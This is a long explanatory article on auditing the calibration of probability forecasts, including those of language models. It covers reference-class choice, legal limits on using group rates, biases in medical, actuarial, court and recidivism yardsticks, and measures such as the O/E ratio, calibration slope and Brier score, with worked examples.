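Checking calibration in more groups helps, but no real tool can be calibrated in every group. As Hu points out, one can always define a group that contains only the people for whom an imperfect tool is wrong, and the tool will be miscalibrated there. A method called *multicalibration* achieves calibration in a large collection of groups, but not in all of them. If someone had a way to find the right class for each person, they could look up that class's rate and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

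Hu's argument limits what a passed check can establish about Emily, but a failed check is still evidence against the tool. The tool overstates the risk for women who score 8 by 12.5 points on average, regardless of which reference class is best for any one of them. An auditor who looked only at race and age would have missed this error.

Höltgen draws a more optimistic conclusion from similar premises, treating every probability as the output of a prediction method that selects facts about a case and turns them into a number. Two forecasters can put a man in the same class and still reach different numbers because they consult different mortality tables. Since there is no correct class to discover, Höltgen writes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Forecasters can choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the sets of cases they care about. Jolie could treat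 87% as her own risk, provided she understood that it depended on a particular model.

That is a good reason to stop searching for the one true class, but we still have to decide which sets of cases to care about. For an insurer, these can be the policies it sells. But a patient who chooses a cancer treatment once has no large set of similar decisions over which errors could average out. Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to assume for a few grave choices.

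Auditors have an advantage over the patient because they examine many predictions. In every reference class, correct probabilities average to that class's base rate, so auditors can test the predictions against each class separately without deciding which one is right for Emily. Roth and Tolbert argue that having many predictions therefore makes the reference class problem less serious, though it remains for each individual.

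Suppose two models both match the known rates for every age group and for each sex, but one gives a certain 500 patients a 20% probability of illness and the other gives them 10%. Those 500 patients form a reference class. If 60 of them, or 12%, fall ill, the result refutes the 20% estimate, and that model's developers can lower its probabilities for the class. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* proves that repeating this procedure quickly produces two models that agree about almost everyone. For the few people on whom the models still disagree, the paper suggests giving each case more time and expert attention, or using whichever probability is more favourable to the person. The procedure needs data on outcomes in each disputed class, which published tables rarely provide.

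### A procedure for auditors

If an auditor has a representative sample of a population and published rates for several groups within it, the model's average probability for each group should match that group's rate. The check is harder when no published rate describes the sample. Suppose a lender has asked a model about 1,000 new restaurants in one state, and the average stated probability of default within two years is 6%. The auditor finds that the state's two-year default rates are 9% for restaurants, 8% for new firms and 4% for all small firms, but finds no rate for new restaurants.

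The auditor should name the classes, with a reason for each, before seeing the model's answers. Otherwise they can easily find a rate that makes the model look good or bad, as the two sides do in Cheng's cancer case. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* similarly argues that the complexity penalty in formulas such as the AIC can't correct the overfitting that results when analysts design models after looking at the data, or include many candidates without a positive reason for each. An auditor can still use a class that depends on the models' answers, such as "cases where two models differ by more than 10 points", as long as they write down the rule in advance.

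The auditor should then report the gap under each defensible class. Here the model's average is 3 points below the rate for restaurants, 2 points below the rate for new firms, and 2 points above the rate for small firms in the state. Even if all three rates are accurate, the auditor can't tell whether the model overstates or understates the risk, and should report the result as unresolved. Averaging the three rates would hide the disagreement. If the model's average had been 2%, it would have been below all three rates, and the choice of class would have affected only the size of the gap.

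The auditor needs outcomes for new restaurants in that state to settle the verdict. Even 50 would help if the auditor blends their default rate with that of a broader class. The auditor should also record the choice of broader class and the weight before the outcomes come in.

### Rates that decision-makers may not use

The law may forbid a decision-maker to act on a group's rate even when the rate is accurate. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required female employees to pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average and so collect pensions for longer. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted the difference in lifespan but held that the higher contributions violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because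 of sex. The Court reasoned that a true generalisation about women did not justify charging each of them more, since many women do not outlive the average man.

The ruling applied to employers and left much of actuarial practice unchanged. The Court said an employer could set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy the largest pension available on the open market. It also did not question using the make-up of a workforce to estimate the total cost of a pension plan.

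The European Union went further with private insurance. A 2004 directive banned sex-based differences in premiums and benefits, but let member states permit them where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged this exemption. In March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment, and struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012.

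Insurers therefore had to stop charging men and women different premiums on new contracts, however accurate their statistics were. European Commission guidelines still allowed them to use data on sex to set their reserves and to price their business as a whole. Insurers could also keep using factors that correlate with sex, such as a car's engine size, if those factors affected risk independently of sex.

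Both rulings limit how a decision-maker may treat individuals, but they don't forbid an auditor from comparing a model's average probability for women with the base rate for women. Privacy law may, however, restrict who can hold the data needed.

The auditor has to allow for the legal rule when interpreting the result. Suppose 10% of men and 6% of women make an insurance claim each year, and an insurer covers equal numbers of both. If its model uses neither sex nor anything that correlates with it, correct probabilities will average 8% for each group. They will understate men's risk by 2 percentage points and overstate women's by the same amount. The auditor should report both gaps and add that an EU insurer could not lawfully respond by charging men more than women.

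## How reliable are registries, actuarial tables and court records as yardsticks?

Even after choosing a group, an auditor can end up with the wrong base rate, because a published figure may count something slightly different from the outcome in the question. The auditor will then judge a correct model to be wrong, and will miss a model's error if it matches the one in the base rate.

### Medicine

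"Do I have diabetes?" is a question about *prevalence*, the share of people who have a disease at a given time. "Will I develop diabetes this year?" is about *incidence*, the rate at which people without the disease develop it. If both are stable over time, a simple formula connects them:

P / (1 − P) = I × D

Here P is the prevalence, I is the yearly incidence among people without the disease, and D is the average number of years people live with it. If 0.6% of people without diabetes develop it each year and then live with it for 20 years, I × D is 0.12 and the prevalence is about 11%. A model that answers 11% for both prevalence and yearly incidence is right about the prevalence but 18 times too high on the incidence.

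Prevalence also depends on whether researchers count undiagnosed cases. Gwira and colleagues found that 11.3% of US adults reported a diabetes diagnosis in interviews between August 2021 and August 2023. Blood tests revealed diabetes in another 4.5%, for a total of 15.8%, so the interviews missed more than a quarter of cases.

Suppose an auditor asks a model how likely each of 1,000 representative adults is to have diabetes, diagnosed or not, and the model's average is exactly right in every weight group. Its answers imply 158 cases. The auditor compares them with the interview rate, which implies 113. The model seems to predict 45 cases too many, over four times the variation that chance typically produces in such a sample. Checking each weight group separately makes the false alarm more alarming:

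| Weight group | Has diabetes (the model's average) | Reports a diagnosis (the yardstick) | Apparent overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight or normal | 6.8% | 5.2% | 1.6 points |
| Overweight | 12.3% | 9.5% | 2.8 points |
| Obesity | 24.2% | 16.3% | 7.9 points |

The auditor might conclude that the model exaggerates the effect of obesity, when in fact the interview misses more cases among people with obesity. If the developers then lowered the model's answers to match the interviews, they would turn a correct model into one that misses 45 cases per 1,000 adults. The 4.5% figure may itself be somewhat too high, because the survey counts a person as diabetic if either of two blood measures is above its threshold, whereas doctors usually want a second abnormal result if the patient has no clear symptoms.

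The tired 45-year-old woman in the diabetes example presumably has no diagnosis, since she is asking, so she needs the rate of diabetes among people without one. Among adults aged 40 to 59, 12.1% have a diagnosis and 5.6% have diabetes without one, so the rate among those with no diagnosis is 5.6/87.9, or 6.4%. Plečko and colleagues, who gave that example, took some of their diabetes rates from a telephone survey, which can't detect diabetes that respondents don't know they have. They wrote their prompts to reflect the survey's questions. That makes the comparison fair, but it tests how well the models estimate the rate of reported diabetes, while the woman is asking whether she has diabetes that hasn't been diagnosed.

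Old figures and adjusted figures can mislead too. Gwira and colleagues also give an age-adjusted prevalence of 14.3%, which is what the 15.8% would be if the population had the age mix of the year 2000. Age adjustment helps researchers compare years, but an auditor checking answers about today's adults needs the unadjusted rate. Age-adjusted prevalence was only 9.7% in 1999–2000, so a model with current knowledge would look far too pessimistic if judged against that figure.

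Auditors have to use old data for outcomes that take years. One of the earlier sample questions was about the chance that a woman in England diagnosed with breast cancer in 2022 would die within five years. Nobody diagnosed that year will have five years of follow-up until 2027, so the yardstick has to come at least partly from earlier patients, who may have had worse treatment.

Death records can be incomplete. For *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005*, Durose, Cooper and Snyder searched the public version of the US Social Security Administration's Death Master File to find out which former prisoners had died. State disclosure laws keep many deaths out of that file. It held around 90% of US deaths for 2005 but only about 45% by 2010, and it was more likely to omit people who died young. If an auditor used a file that was 45% complete to follow patients whose true death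 rate was 20%, the recorded rate would be 9%. Dividing 9% by 0.45 recovers the 20%, but the same correction would be too small for young patients.

Registries also lose touch with people who move away. If a registry enrols 1,000 patients and loses contact with 200, and 160 of the other 800 die, the death rate is 20% provided that the missing patients died at the same rate. A registry that counts the missing patients as alive will publish 16%, the lowest possible rate, but the true rate could be as high as 36% if they have all died.

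Deaths from other causes can also make a yardstick misleading. Suppose that, of 1,000 elderly men, 200 develop a certain cancer within five years and 300 others die of something else. In the next five years, 100 of the remaining 500 develop the cancer. The ten-year risk is 300 in 1,000, or 30%. A common statistical method treats the men who died of other causes as if they had left the study. The risk is 20% in each period, so this method gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, the risk in an imaginary world where nobody dies of anything else. The "net survival" that cancer registries often publish also describes that imaginary world, so it is the wrong yardstick for the breast cancer question, which was about death from any cause.

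Recorded rates also reflect the effects of treatment. If a disease kills 30% of untreated patients and 10% of treated ones, and 90% of patients get treatment, the registry will show a death rate of 12%. The correct answer to someone who asks about the risk without treatment is 30%, but that would look two and a half times too high against the registry's overall rate. Using the registry's death rate for untreated patients may not solve the problem, since some people go untreated because they are too frail for treatment.

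### Insurance and finance

A life table lists the chance of dying within a year at each age. A *period* table uses death rates from one year, or a few years, for all ages. A *cohort* table gives the death rates of people born in the same year as they age, using forecasts for future years.

The difference between period and cohort tables matters for long-range questions. Suppose that 10% of 85-year-olds now die within a year, and that death rates at every age are falling by 1.5% a year. A man who is 65 today will reach 85 in 20 years, when the rate will be 10% × 0.985²⁰, or 7.4%. A model that allows for this improvement will look too optimistic against a current period table, which would still show 10%. In most countries, a table for 2020 or 2021 would make it look even more optimistic, because those years include many deaths from COVID-19. The cohort table fits the question better, but part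 of it is a forecast, so a gap between the table and the model's probability may be the actuary's error rather than the model's.

Insurers' tables describe people who differ from the general population. Applicants for life insurance usually have to answer health questions, so new policyholders die at lower rates than other people their age. People who buy annuities, which pay an income for life, also tend to live longer, since few people who expect to die soon would want one. Some tables give larger policies more weight, so they mostly reflect richer customers. Tables for setting an insurer's reserves may also include a deliberate safety margin, which an auditor has to remove before comparing the tables with a model's best estimate.

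In lending, the main problem is that "default" has several definitions. Under international rules on bank capital, a borrower is in default when they are more than 90 days late on a significant debt, or when the bank considers them unlikely to pay in full. Credit-rating agencies also count some deals in which a struggling company persuades its bondholders to accept less than it promised. Other sources count only bankruptcies, or loans written off by the lender. In a portfolio of 1,000 loans, 80 borrowers might fall 30 days behind, 45 fall 90 days behind, 30 have their loans written off and 12 go bankrupt. The default rate could then be from 1.2% to 8%, depending on the definition.

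Default rates also swing with the economy. If 3% of small firms default in each of eight ordinary years and 8% in each of two recession years, the long-run average is 4%. A model that always states 4% is right on average over the decade, but its figure is too high in every ordinary year and half the true rate in each recession year. Both kinds of rate have legitimate uses. Bank-capital rules require long-run averages, while international accounting rules require lenders to allow for current conditions and forecasts when they estimate loan losses. The earlier sample question covered the 24 months after a loan was taken out in January 2024, so its yardstick should be the default rate for those two years.

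Even a large sample of loans from a single year can give a poor estimate of the long-run default rate. If 10,000 loans default independently at a rate of 4%, chance would typically move the yearly rate by only 0.2 points. But a recession hurts many borrowers at once, and in this example it raises the rate by 5 points. One year of outcomes is therefore closer to a single observation than to 10,000 for judging a model's long-run accuracy.

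### Which disputes reach a judgment

Court records leave out disputes that nobody took to court. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, a 1990 article on employment discrimination cases, describes disputes as a pyramid, with those that reach court near the top, and calls the pyramid for employment discrimination particularly "fat bottomed". The people who sue may also be unusual. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) proposes that some people sue because they mind litigation less than others do. In its data on over 200,000 federal cases, individual plaintiffs went to trial more often than other plaintiffs and won less often.

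Most filed cases never reach trial, and Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that those that do are not a random sample. In their model, the plaintiff wins if the defendant behaved badly enough to cross a threshold set by law. Both sides know the threshold, but each judges the defendant's conduct with some error, so they form different estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning.

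The plaintiff will reject any offer worth less than a trial, and the defendant will not pay more than a trial would be expected to cost. No settlement can satisfy both if

P₁ − P₂ > (C − S) / J

where P₁ is the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, P₂ is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the amount of damages. If a trial costs $20,000 more than a settlement and the damages are $100,000, the case goes to trial only if the estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

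Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, give an example of why such differences arise mainly in close cases. The defendant places the case one standard deviation lower on the line than the plaintiff does. If the plaintiff places it at the threshold, the plaintiff's estimate is 50% and the defendant's is 16%. At the costs above, that 34-point gap is enough for a trial. If the plaintiff places it two standard deviations below the threshold, the estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, and the case settles. Trials therefore consist mostly of close cases, and Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of trials, whatever share of all disputes they would have won.

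Critics have mostly attacked the prediction of a 50% win rate. Lee and Klerman proved in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (2016) that it follows from the model's assumptions, but only as the two sides' errors approach zero, when almost no cases would go to trial. Priest and Klein thought reality was close to that limit because only about 1% of US cases went to trial. But judges end many other cases by ruling on a motion, and Klerman and Lee put the US settlement rate at around two-thirds. Other scholars changed the assumption about what each side knows. Hylton showed that the better-informed side would generally win more often, and Shavell showed that any win rate was possible. The more basic claim, that trials are not a random sample, holds in nearly all of these models.

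The evidence mostly suggests that tried cases are a biased sample of all legal claims, but the direction of the bias varies. Klerman and Lee describe a study by Studdert and Mello, who had experts review both settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the rest. If 600 of 1,000 claims involved an error, 60 of those and 92 of the others would go to trial. Even if the courts decided every case correctly, plaintiffs would win only 60 of 152 trials, or 39%. A model's correct estimate that 60% of claims were valid would then look 21 points too high against the trial records.

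Klerman found the opposite bias in thirteenth-century private prosecutions. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled, and juries found 37% of those defendants guilty, compared with 82% in cases without a settlement. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) reports that the average settlement in New York records was very close to the average judgment, which suggests little bias either way. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction to turn a trial win rate into a rate for all disputes.

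Databases that include settlements often misclassify them. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the outcomes of 102,721 civil cases in 12 US states from their filings. It counted 44% as losses for the plaintiff, 22% as wins and 34% as settlements. But many private settlements appear in court records only as voluntary dismissals, which the paper counts as losses. An earlier study estimated that about two-thirds of cases in two federal districts settled. If the same share settled here, and all the hidden settlements were counted as losses, plaintiffs would have lost only about 11% of the cases. An AI that correctly gave an 11% chance of losing would then appear to understate the risk by a factor of four.

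Courts and judges also differ. When Lera and colleagues trained a forecasting system on some states and tested it on others, it predicted 54% of outcomes correctly, compared with 61% in their main test. Details about the judge and law firms added little once the system had the facts and the results of similar cases. Still, if one judge grants 20% of a type of request and a colleague with the same caseload grants 40%, the court's average of 30% is right only for someone who doesn't know which judge will decide.

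### One group of prisoners, six rates of reoffending

Courts and parole boards often want to know how likely a person is to reoffend. Durose and colleagues followed people released from state prisons in 2005 and measured *recidivism*, or reoffending, in six ways:

| Outcome after release | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 67.8% | 76.6% |
| Arrest that led to a court adjudication | 49.8% | 60.0% |
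| Arrest that led to a conviction | 45.2% | 55.4% |
| Arrest that led to a jail or prison sentence | 36.2% | 44.9% |
| Arrest that led to a prison sentence | 22.0% | 28.2% |
| Return to prison for any reason | 49.7% | 55.1% |

If a model's average estimate for "reoffending within five years" was 55%, it would match the conviction rate, but it would be about 22 points below the arrest rate and nearly double the rate of new prison sentences. It would also match the return-to-prison rate, but that rate covers a different set of people. It includes those sent back for a technical violation, such as failing a drug test, and excludes those whose new conviction led only to probation or jail. None of the six rates measures crime itself, because police never learn of many offences and sometimes arrest innocent people.

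Sources that report "rearrest" may count different things. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Recidivism After Release from Prison* counts only arrests within Wisconsin, whereas Durose and colleagues counted arrests in any state. About 11% of the people they followed had at least one arrest outside the state that released them. The length of follow-up also matters. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (2021) reports that 66% of that group had a new arrest within three years and 82% within ten.

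A recorded rate can change while behaviour stays the same. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, Durose and colleagues found that the share arrested within three years rose from 66.9% for people released from prison in 1994 to 71.6% for those released in 2005. The share arrested for violent crimes, which police had always recorded fairly completely, hardly changed (21.3% and 21.8%). Better recording of minor arrests may therefore explain much of the rise.

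More recently, policy has changed recidivism figures. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) covers the newest national group. Within five years, 71% were arrested and 46% returned to prison, compared with a 55% return rate for the 2005 group. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation, notes that at least two dozen states had limited or banned reimprisonment for technical violations, which may account for much of the fall. A model that learned the older rate would now overstate the risk of returning to prison, even if former prisoners behaved as before.

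### A checklist for documenting a yardstick

An auditor should record five things about a yardstick before comparing a model with it. The example here is the 71% arrest rate for people released in 2012, with details from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism Patterns Explorer*.

- Population: Whom does the rate describe, and whom does it leave out? A sample of about 92,100 people represents some 408,300 released from state prisons in 34 states. It leaves out federal prisoners and the other 16 states.
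- Period: When did the cases begin, and how long did the follow-up last? These people left prison in 2012, and the follow-up lasted five years.
- Outcome definition: What exactly counts? Here it is at least one arrest, inside or outside the state that held the person.
- Completeness: What share of real outcomes reaches the records? One test is to search for events that must have happened. For the 2005 group, Durose and colleagues looked for a sentence that preceded each person's time in prison, and found one in 93% of cases.
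- Sampling error: How far could the rate be off because it comes from a sample? The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For men released in 2012, it is 71.7% plus or minus 0.5 points, which is tiny beside the 25-point difference between the overall arrest and return-to-prison rates.

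## How is the gap between stated and actual rates measured?

Suppose a lender asks a model for the chance that each of 2,000 borrowers will default within a year. The model gives 2% for half of them and 10% for the other half. A year later, 15 borrowers in the 2% half (1.5%) and 65 in the 10% half (6.5%) have defaulted. The model ranked the two halves correctly, but both of its probabilities look too high.

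Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration. *Mean calibration* requires only that the average stated probability match the overall rate. *Weak calibration* also requires the probabilities to have about the right spread. *Moderate calibration*, the ordinary sense of the word, requires the observed rate to match at every stated probability. *Strong calibration* requires a match for every possible description of a case. According to *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, a model that reaches one level also reaches all the levels below it.

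### The average and the O/E ratio

The averaging check in the diabetes example tested mean calibration, also called calibration-in-the-large. The lender's model gave an average default probability of 6%, but 80 of the 2,000 borrowers (4%) defaulted, so its average was 2 percentage points too high.

A gap of two percentage points would matter little for an outcome that happens half the time, but here the model predicted 50% more defaults than occurred. The O/E ratio shows this by dividing the observed number of events by the expected number, which is the sum of the stated probabilities. The expected number is 1,000 × 0.02 + 1,000 × 0.10 = 120, and 80 defaults occurred, so O/E is 80/120, or 0.67. A ratio below 1 means that the model overstates risk. Some researchers report the inverse, E/O, which here would be 1.5.

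Actuaries call this measure the *actual-to-expected ratio*. They divide the number of deaths among a group of policyholders by the number expected from a life table, and usually give the result as a percentage. They often also calculate the ratio using insured amounts instead of numbers of deaths, in which case the death of one heavily insured person can change it substantially.

Chance affects the observed count, so the ratio needs an interval. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, give the usual approximation for the standard error of its logarithm:

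SE(ln O/E) = √((1 − φ) / (N · φ))

Here N is the number of cases and φ is the rate of the outcome, so N · φ is the number of events. For the loans, the formula gives √(0.96/80), or 0.110. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.215, and e^0.215 is 1.24. Dividing and multiplying 0.67 by 1.24 gives a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.83. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap if the borrowers defaulted independently of one another.

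In a published-rate check, the auditor can still calculate a ratio by dividing the published rate by the average stated probability. The earlier formula for uncertainty does not apply, because the uncertainty comes from the published rate and the choice of sample. The slope, the curve and the Brier score, described below, all require outcomes for the individual cases.

Even widely used formulas can have an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio far from 1. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of death for heart-surgery patients. As patients and surgical practice changed, it came to predict more than twice as many deaths as occurred, an O/E ratio below 0.5 (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024, *Perioperative risk scores*).

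### The intercept and slope

An O/E ratio of 0.67 could mean that every probability was too high by the same factor, or that the low ones were right and the high ones much too high. To tell these apart, statisticians fit a straight line to the logarithms of the odds:

logit(p) = α + β · logit(π), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Here π is the stated probability and p is the actual rate among cases with that stated probability. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1.

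The lender's model gave probabilities of 2% and 10%, which are −3.89 and −2.20 on this scale, or 1.69 apart. The observed rates of 1.5% and 6.5% are −4.18 and −2.67, or 1.52 apart. The slope is 1.52/1.69, or 0.90. A slope below 1 means that the stated probabilities are too spread out. But the 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 1.23, which includes 1, so 80 defaults are too few to show whether the spread is wrong.

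An auditor can calculate the intercept in two ways, which measure different things. To measure the average error, the auditor fixes the slope at 1 and finds the intercept that makes the expected number of defaults equal the observed 80. The result is −0.44, so the model's odds should be multiplied by e^−0.44, or about 0.65. If the auditor instead estimates the intercept and slope together, the intercept is −0.70. This is the height of the line at a stated probability of 50%, which the model assigned to no one. A report should therefore specify which intercept it uses.

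Van Calster and colleagues give a real example in which both measures were poor. Researchers developed a formula for diagnosing blocked coronary arteries using data from 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the condition. Others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had it. The formula overstated the risk in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04, although the two rates alone might have suggested the opposite. Its probabilities were also too extreme, with a slope of 0.63.

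Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, argue that the slope does not necessarily measure calibration, although 30 of the 40 papers they examined that used it explicitly interpreted it that way. If a model doubled the correct odds for every borrower, all its probabilities would be wrong, but its slope would still be exactly 1.

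### The calibration curve and strong calibration

To test moderate calibration, the auditor plots the observed rate against the stated probability and checks how far the points fall from the diagonal, where the two are equal. The loan example has only two points. At a stated 2%, the observed rate was 1.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. At a stated 10%, it was 6.5%, with an interval of 5.1% to 8.2%. The first interval includes 2%, so that estimate could be correct. The clear evidence of overstatement comes from the 10% group, whose interval lies entirely below 10%.

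If a model gives many different probabilities, the auditor can group similar ones or fit a smooth curve. The curve can show errors that the intercept and slope miss. For example, a model might understate low and high risks and overstate those in the middle, and still have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1.

A reliable calibration curve requires a lot of data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients given a risk below 5%, the observed rates on the curves ranged from 0% to about 30%. At a stated risk of 90%, they ranged from about 60% to 100%. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without, and consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope for small samples. The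 loan example has only 80 defaults, well below that minimum.

Older studies often use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead of the curve. The test groups cases by stated risk and produces a single P value. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises against it because the P value can change with the arbitrary choice of groups and doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

A perfect curve can still hide large errors within groups. In the earlier example of Emily, a risk score was right on average but too high for women. Auditors can catch such errors by applying the same measures to each named group separately.

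Strong calibration requires the stated probability to match the actual rate for every possible description of a case, which is why Van Calster and colleagues call it "utopic". Twenty yes-or-no facts about a borrower allow 1,048,576 different descriptions, so a sample of 2,000 borrowers would contain no cases for almost all of them. The problem is worse for language models because they can read free text, and two borrowers will rarely have identical files.

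### The Brier score and the constant forecast

The Brier score measures calibration and the ability to separate cases in a single number. For each case, the auditor takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. The score is the average, and lower is better. A borrower who was given 10% and defaulted adds (0.10 − 1)², or 0.81, and one who was given 10% and repaid adds 0.01. For all the loans, the score is:

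(15 × 0.9604 + 985 × 0.0004 + 65 × 0.81 + 935 × 0.01) / 2,000 = 0.0384

By this measure, the model did no better than someone who knew only the overall default rate, even though its score of 0.0384 seems close to a perfect 0. Forecasting 4% for every borrower would have given the same score, (80 × 0.9216 + 1,920 × 0.0016) / 2,000 = 0.0384.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts, which explain the tie:

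Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed rate at that probability. Despite the name, a high value is bad. Here it is ½ × (0.02 − 0.015)² + ½ × (0.10 − 0.065)² = 0.000625.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the observed rate at each stated probability and the overall rate. Here it is ½ × (0.015 − 0.04)² + ½ × (0.065 − 0.04)² = 0.000625.
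- Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate. Here it is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384.

A constant forecast of 4% has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0, so its score equals the uncertainty. The model gained 0.000625 by separating safer borrowers from riskier ones and lost the same amount by overstating the risk of both. If it had given 1.5% and 6.5% instead, it would have scored 0.0378, better than the constant forecast. Its probabilities therefore contain useful information that a later adjustment could recover.

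An auditor should always include a constant forecast for comparison, because the Brier score depends heavily on how common the outcome is. The best constant forecast gives every case the outcome's actual rate, and it scores 0.25 when that rate is 50%, 0.0384 at 4% and 0.0099 at 1%. Lower scores are better, so a very poor model of a rare outcome can score much better than an excellent model of a common one.

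When scores are close, the choice of constant forecast can also determine whether the model beats it. The 4% in the example was calculated from the outcomes, so nobody could have known it in advance. If the published default rate had been 5%, a constant forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0385, and the model would have beaten it very narrowly. The fairest comparison is with a rate that was available when the model answered, but if the model also does worse than the sample rate, the auditor should report that too.

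A simpler measure, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, would be a poor substitute, because someone who predicted "no default" for every borrower would be right 96% of the time. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends *proper* measures, for which the correct probabilities give the best expected result. The Brier score has this property.

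Strong current models can also score worse than a constant forecast. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra query formulas that predicted outcomes after a stroke. It listed unexpected relationships it found in the formulas and gave the probability that each would also hold in later patients. These probabilities had an AUC of 0.66, almost the same as the lender's model, but a Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Of the 601 relationships that were not already established, only 68 held, so a constant 11% would have scored about 0.10 on those.

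### Eighteen models that did worse than prevalence

A study of respiratory infections shows how important it is to choose the right comparator. In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used records of 21,395 patients from seven hospitals in Sichuan, China. They trained conventional machine-learning models, not language models, to estimate the chance that a patient carried each of 18 pathogens. The models used only basic facts such as age, occupation and time of year.

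The models ranked patients fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.77. Their average Brier score was 0.0838, about 1% better than the 0.0847 that Hu and colleagues give as the expected score for a forecast based on prevalence alone. They conclude that the models' probabilities added little to the prevalence.

The true result appears to be much worse. Always forecasting a pathogen's prevalence, p, scores p(1 − p). Averaged over the 18 pathogens, using the prevalences in the paper, that is about 0.038, less than half the models' score. All 18 models did worse than prevalence alone. For example, the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* was present in 15.4% of patients, so a constant forecast would score 0.130, but the model scored 0.189.

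The training method probably explains most of this. The researchers gave extra weight to patients who had the pathogen, so that this group counted as much in total as the patients without it. This can help a model recognise rare cases, but it also raises the probabilities, as if half of all patients were infected. The slopes averaged 0.41, which means the probabilities were also far too spread out. Hu and colleagues rightly warn against reading them as risks.

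### How many cases are enough?

The precision of the O/E ratio depends mainly on the number of events, not the number of cases. If the outcome is rare, it takes roughly 420 events to bring the 95% interval to within about 10% of the ratio either way. The formula for the standard error gives these sample sizes:

| Rate of the outcome | Cases needed for O/E to within about 10% | Cases needed for O/E to within about 20% |
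|---|---|---|
| 40% | 630 | 170 |
| 10% | 3,800 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 21,000 | 5,700 |
| 0.5% | 84,000 | 23,000 |

An auditor needs far fewer cases to detect that a model is wrong by a factor of two than to detect a small error. The 80 defaults in the loan example were enough to show an overstatement of 50%, but would have been too few to show one of 10%.

Estimating the calibration slope usually takes more data than estimating the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E). Riley and colleagues calculated how much data is needed to test a formula that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, assuming that 43% would. Estimating O/E to within about 11% required 182 events, while estimating the slope to within 0.15 required 408 events, in 949 patients. Estimating the slope to within 0.10 would have required 918 events.

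At lower rates, the same precision takes many more patients. *Development and Validation of Multivariable Prediction Models for In-Hospital Death, 30-Day Death* covers patients who had hip fracture surgery, 5.8% of whom died within 30 days. It gives a minimum of 13,751 patients, with 798 deaths, to meet its targets for O/E, AUC and slope together. The minimum is that high because the slope had to be estimated to within 0.10 either way. The O/E target was loose enough for about 16 deaths to meet it.

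Common rules of thumb put the number of events needed at 100 or 200. Riley and colleagues call these a starting point, because the number also depends on how widely the model's probabilities vary. If nearly all cases have similar stated probabilities, a slope is hard to estimate.

### Does verification get harder as errors get rarer?

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that better AI models are harder to audit because they make fewer errors for an auditor to study. The paper is about a model's confidence in its own answers. Its target is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring whether the gap is positive or negative. Wang proves that even the best method cannot, in the worst case, estimate this with an error much smaller than about

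(L · ε / m)^(1/3)

where ε is the share of answers that are wrong, m is the number of answers the auditor has checked, and L limits how sharply the gap can change between similar levels of confidence. With 14,042 questions, an error rate of 15% and L equal to 1, this comes to 2.2 percentage points. Because of the cube root, halving the figure would take eight times as many questions. Wang also finds a threshold at m × ε ≈ 1, the point at which the auditor expects to see one error, and describes miscalibration below it as undetectable by any method.

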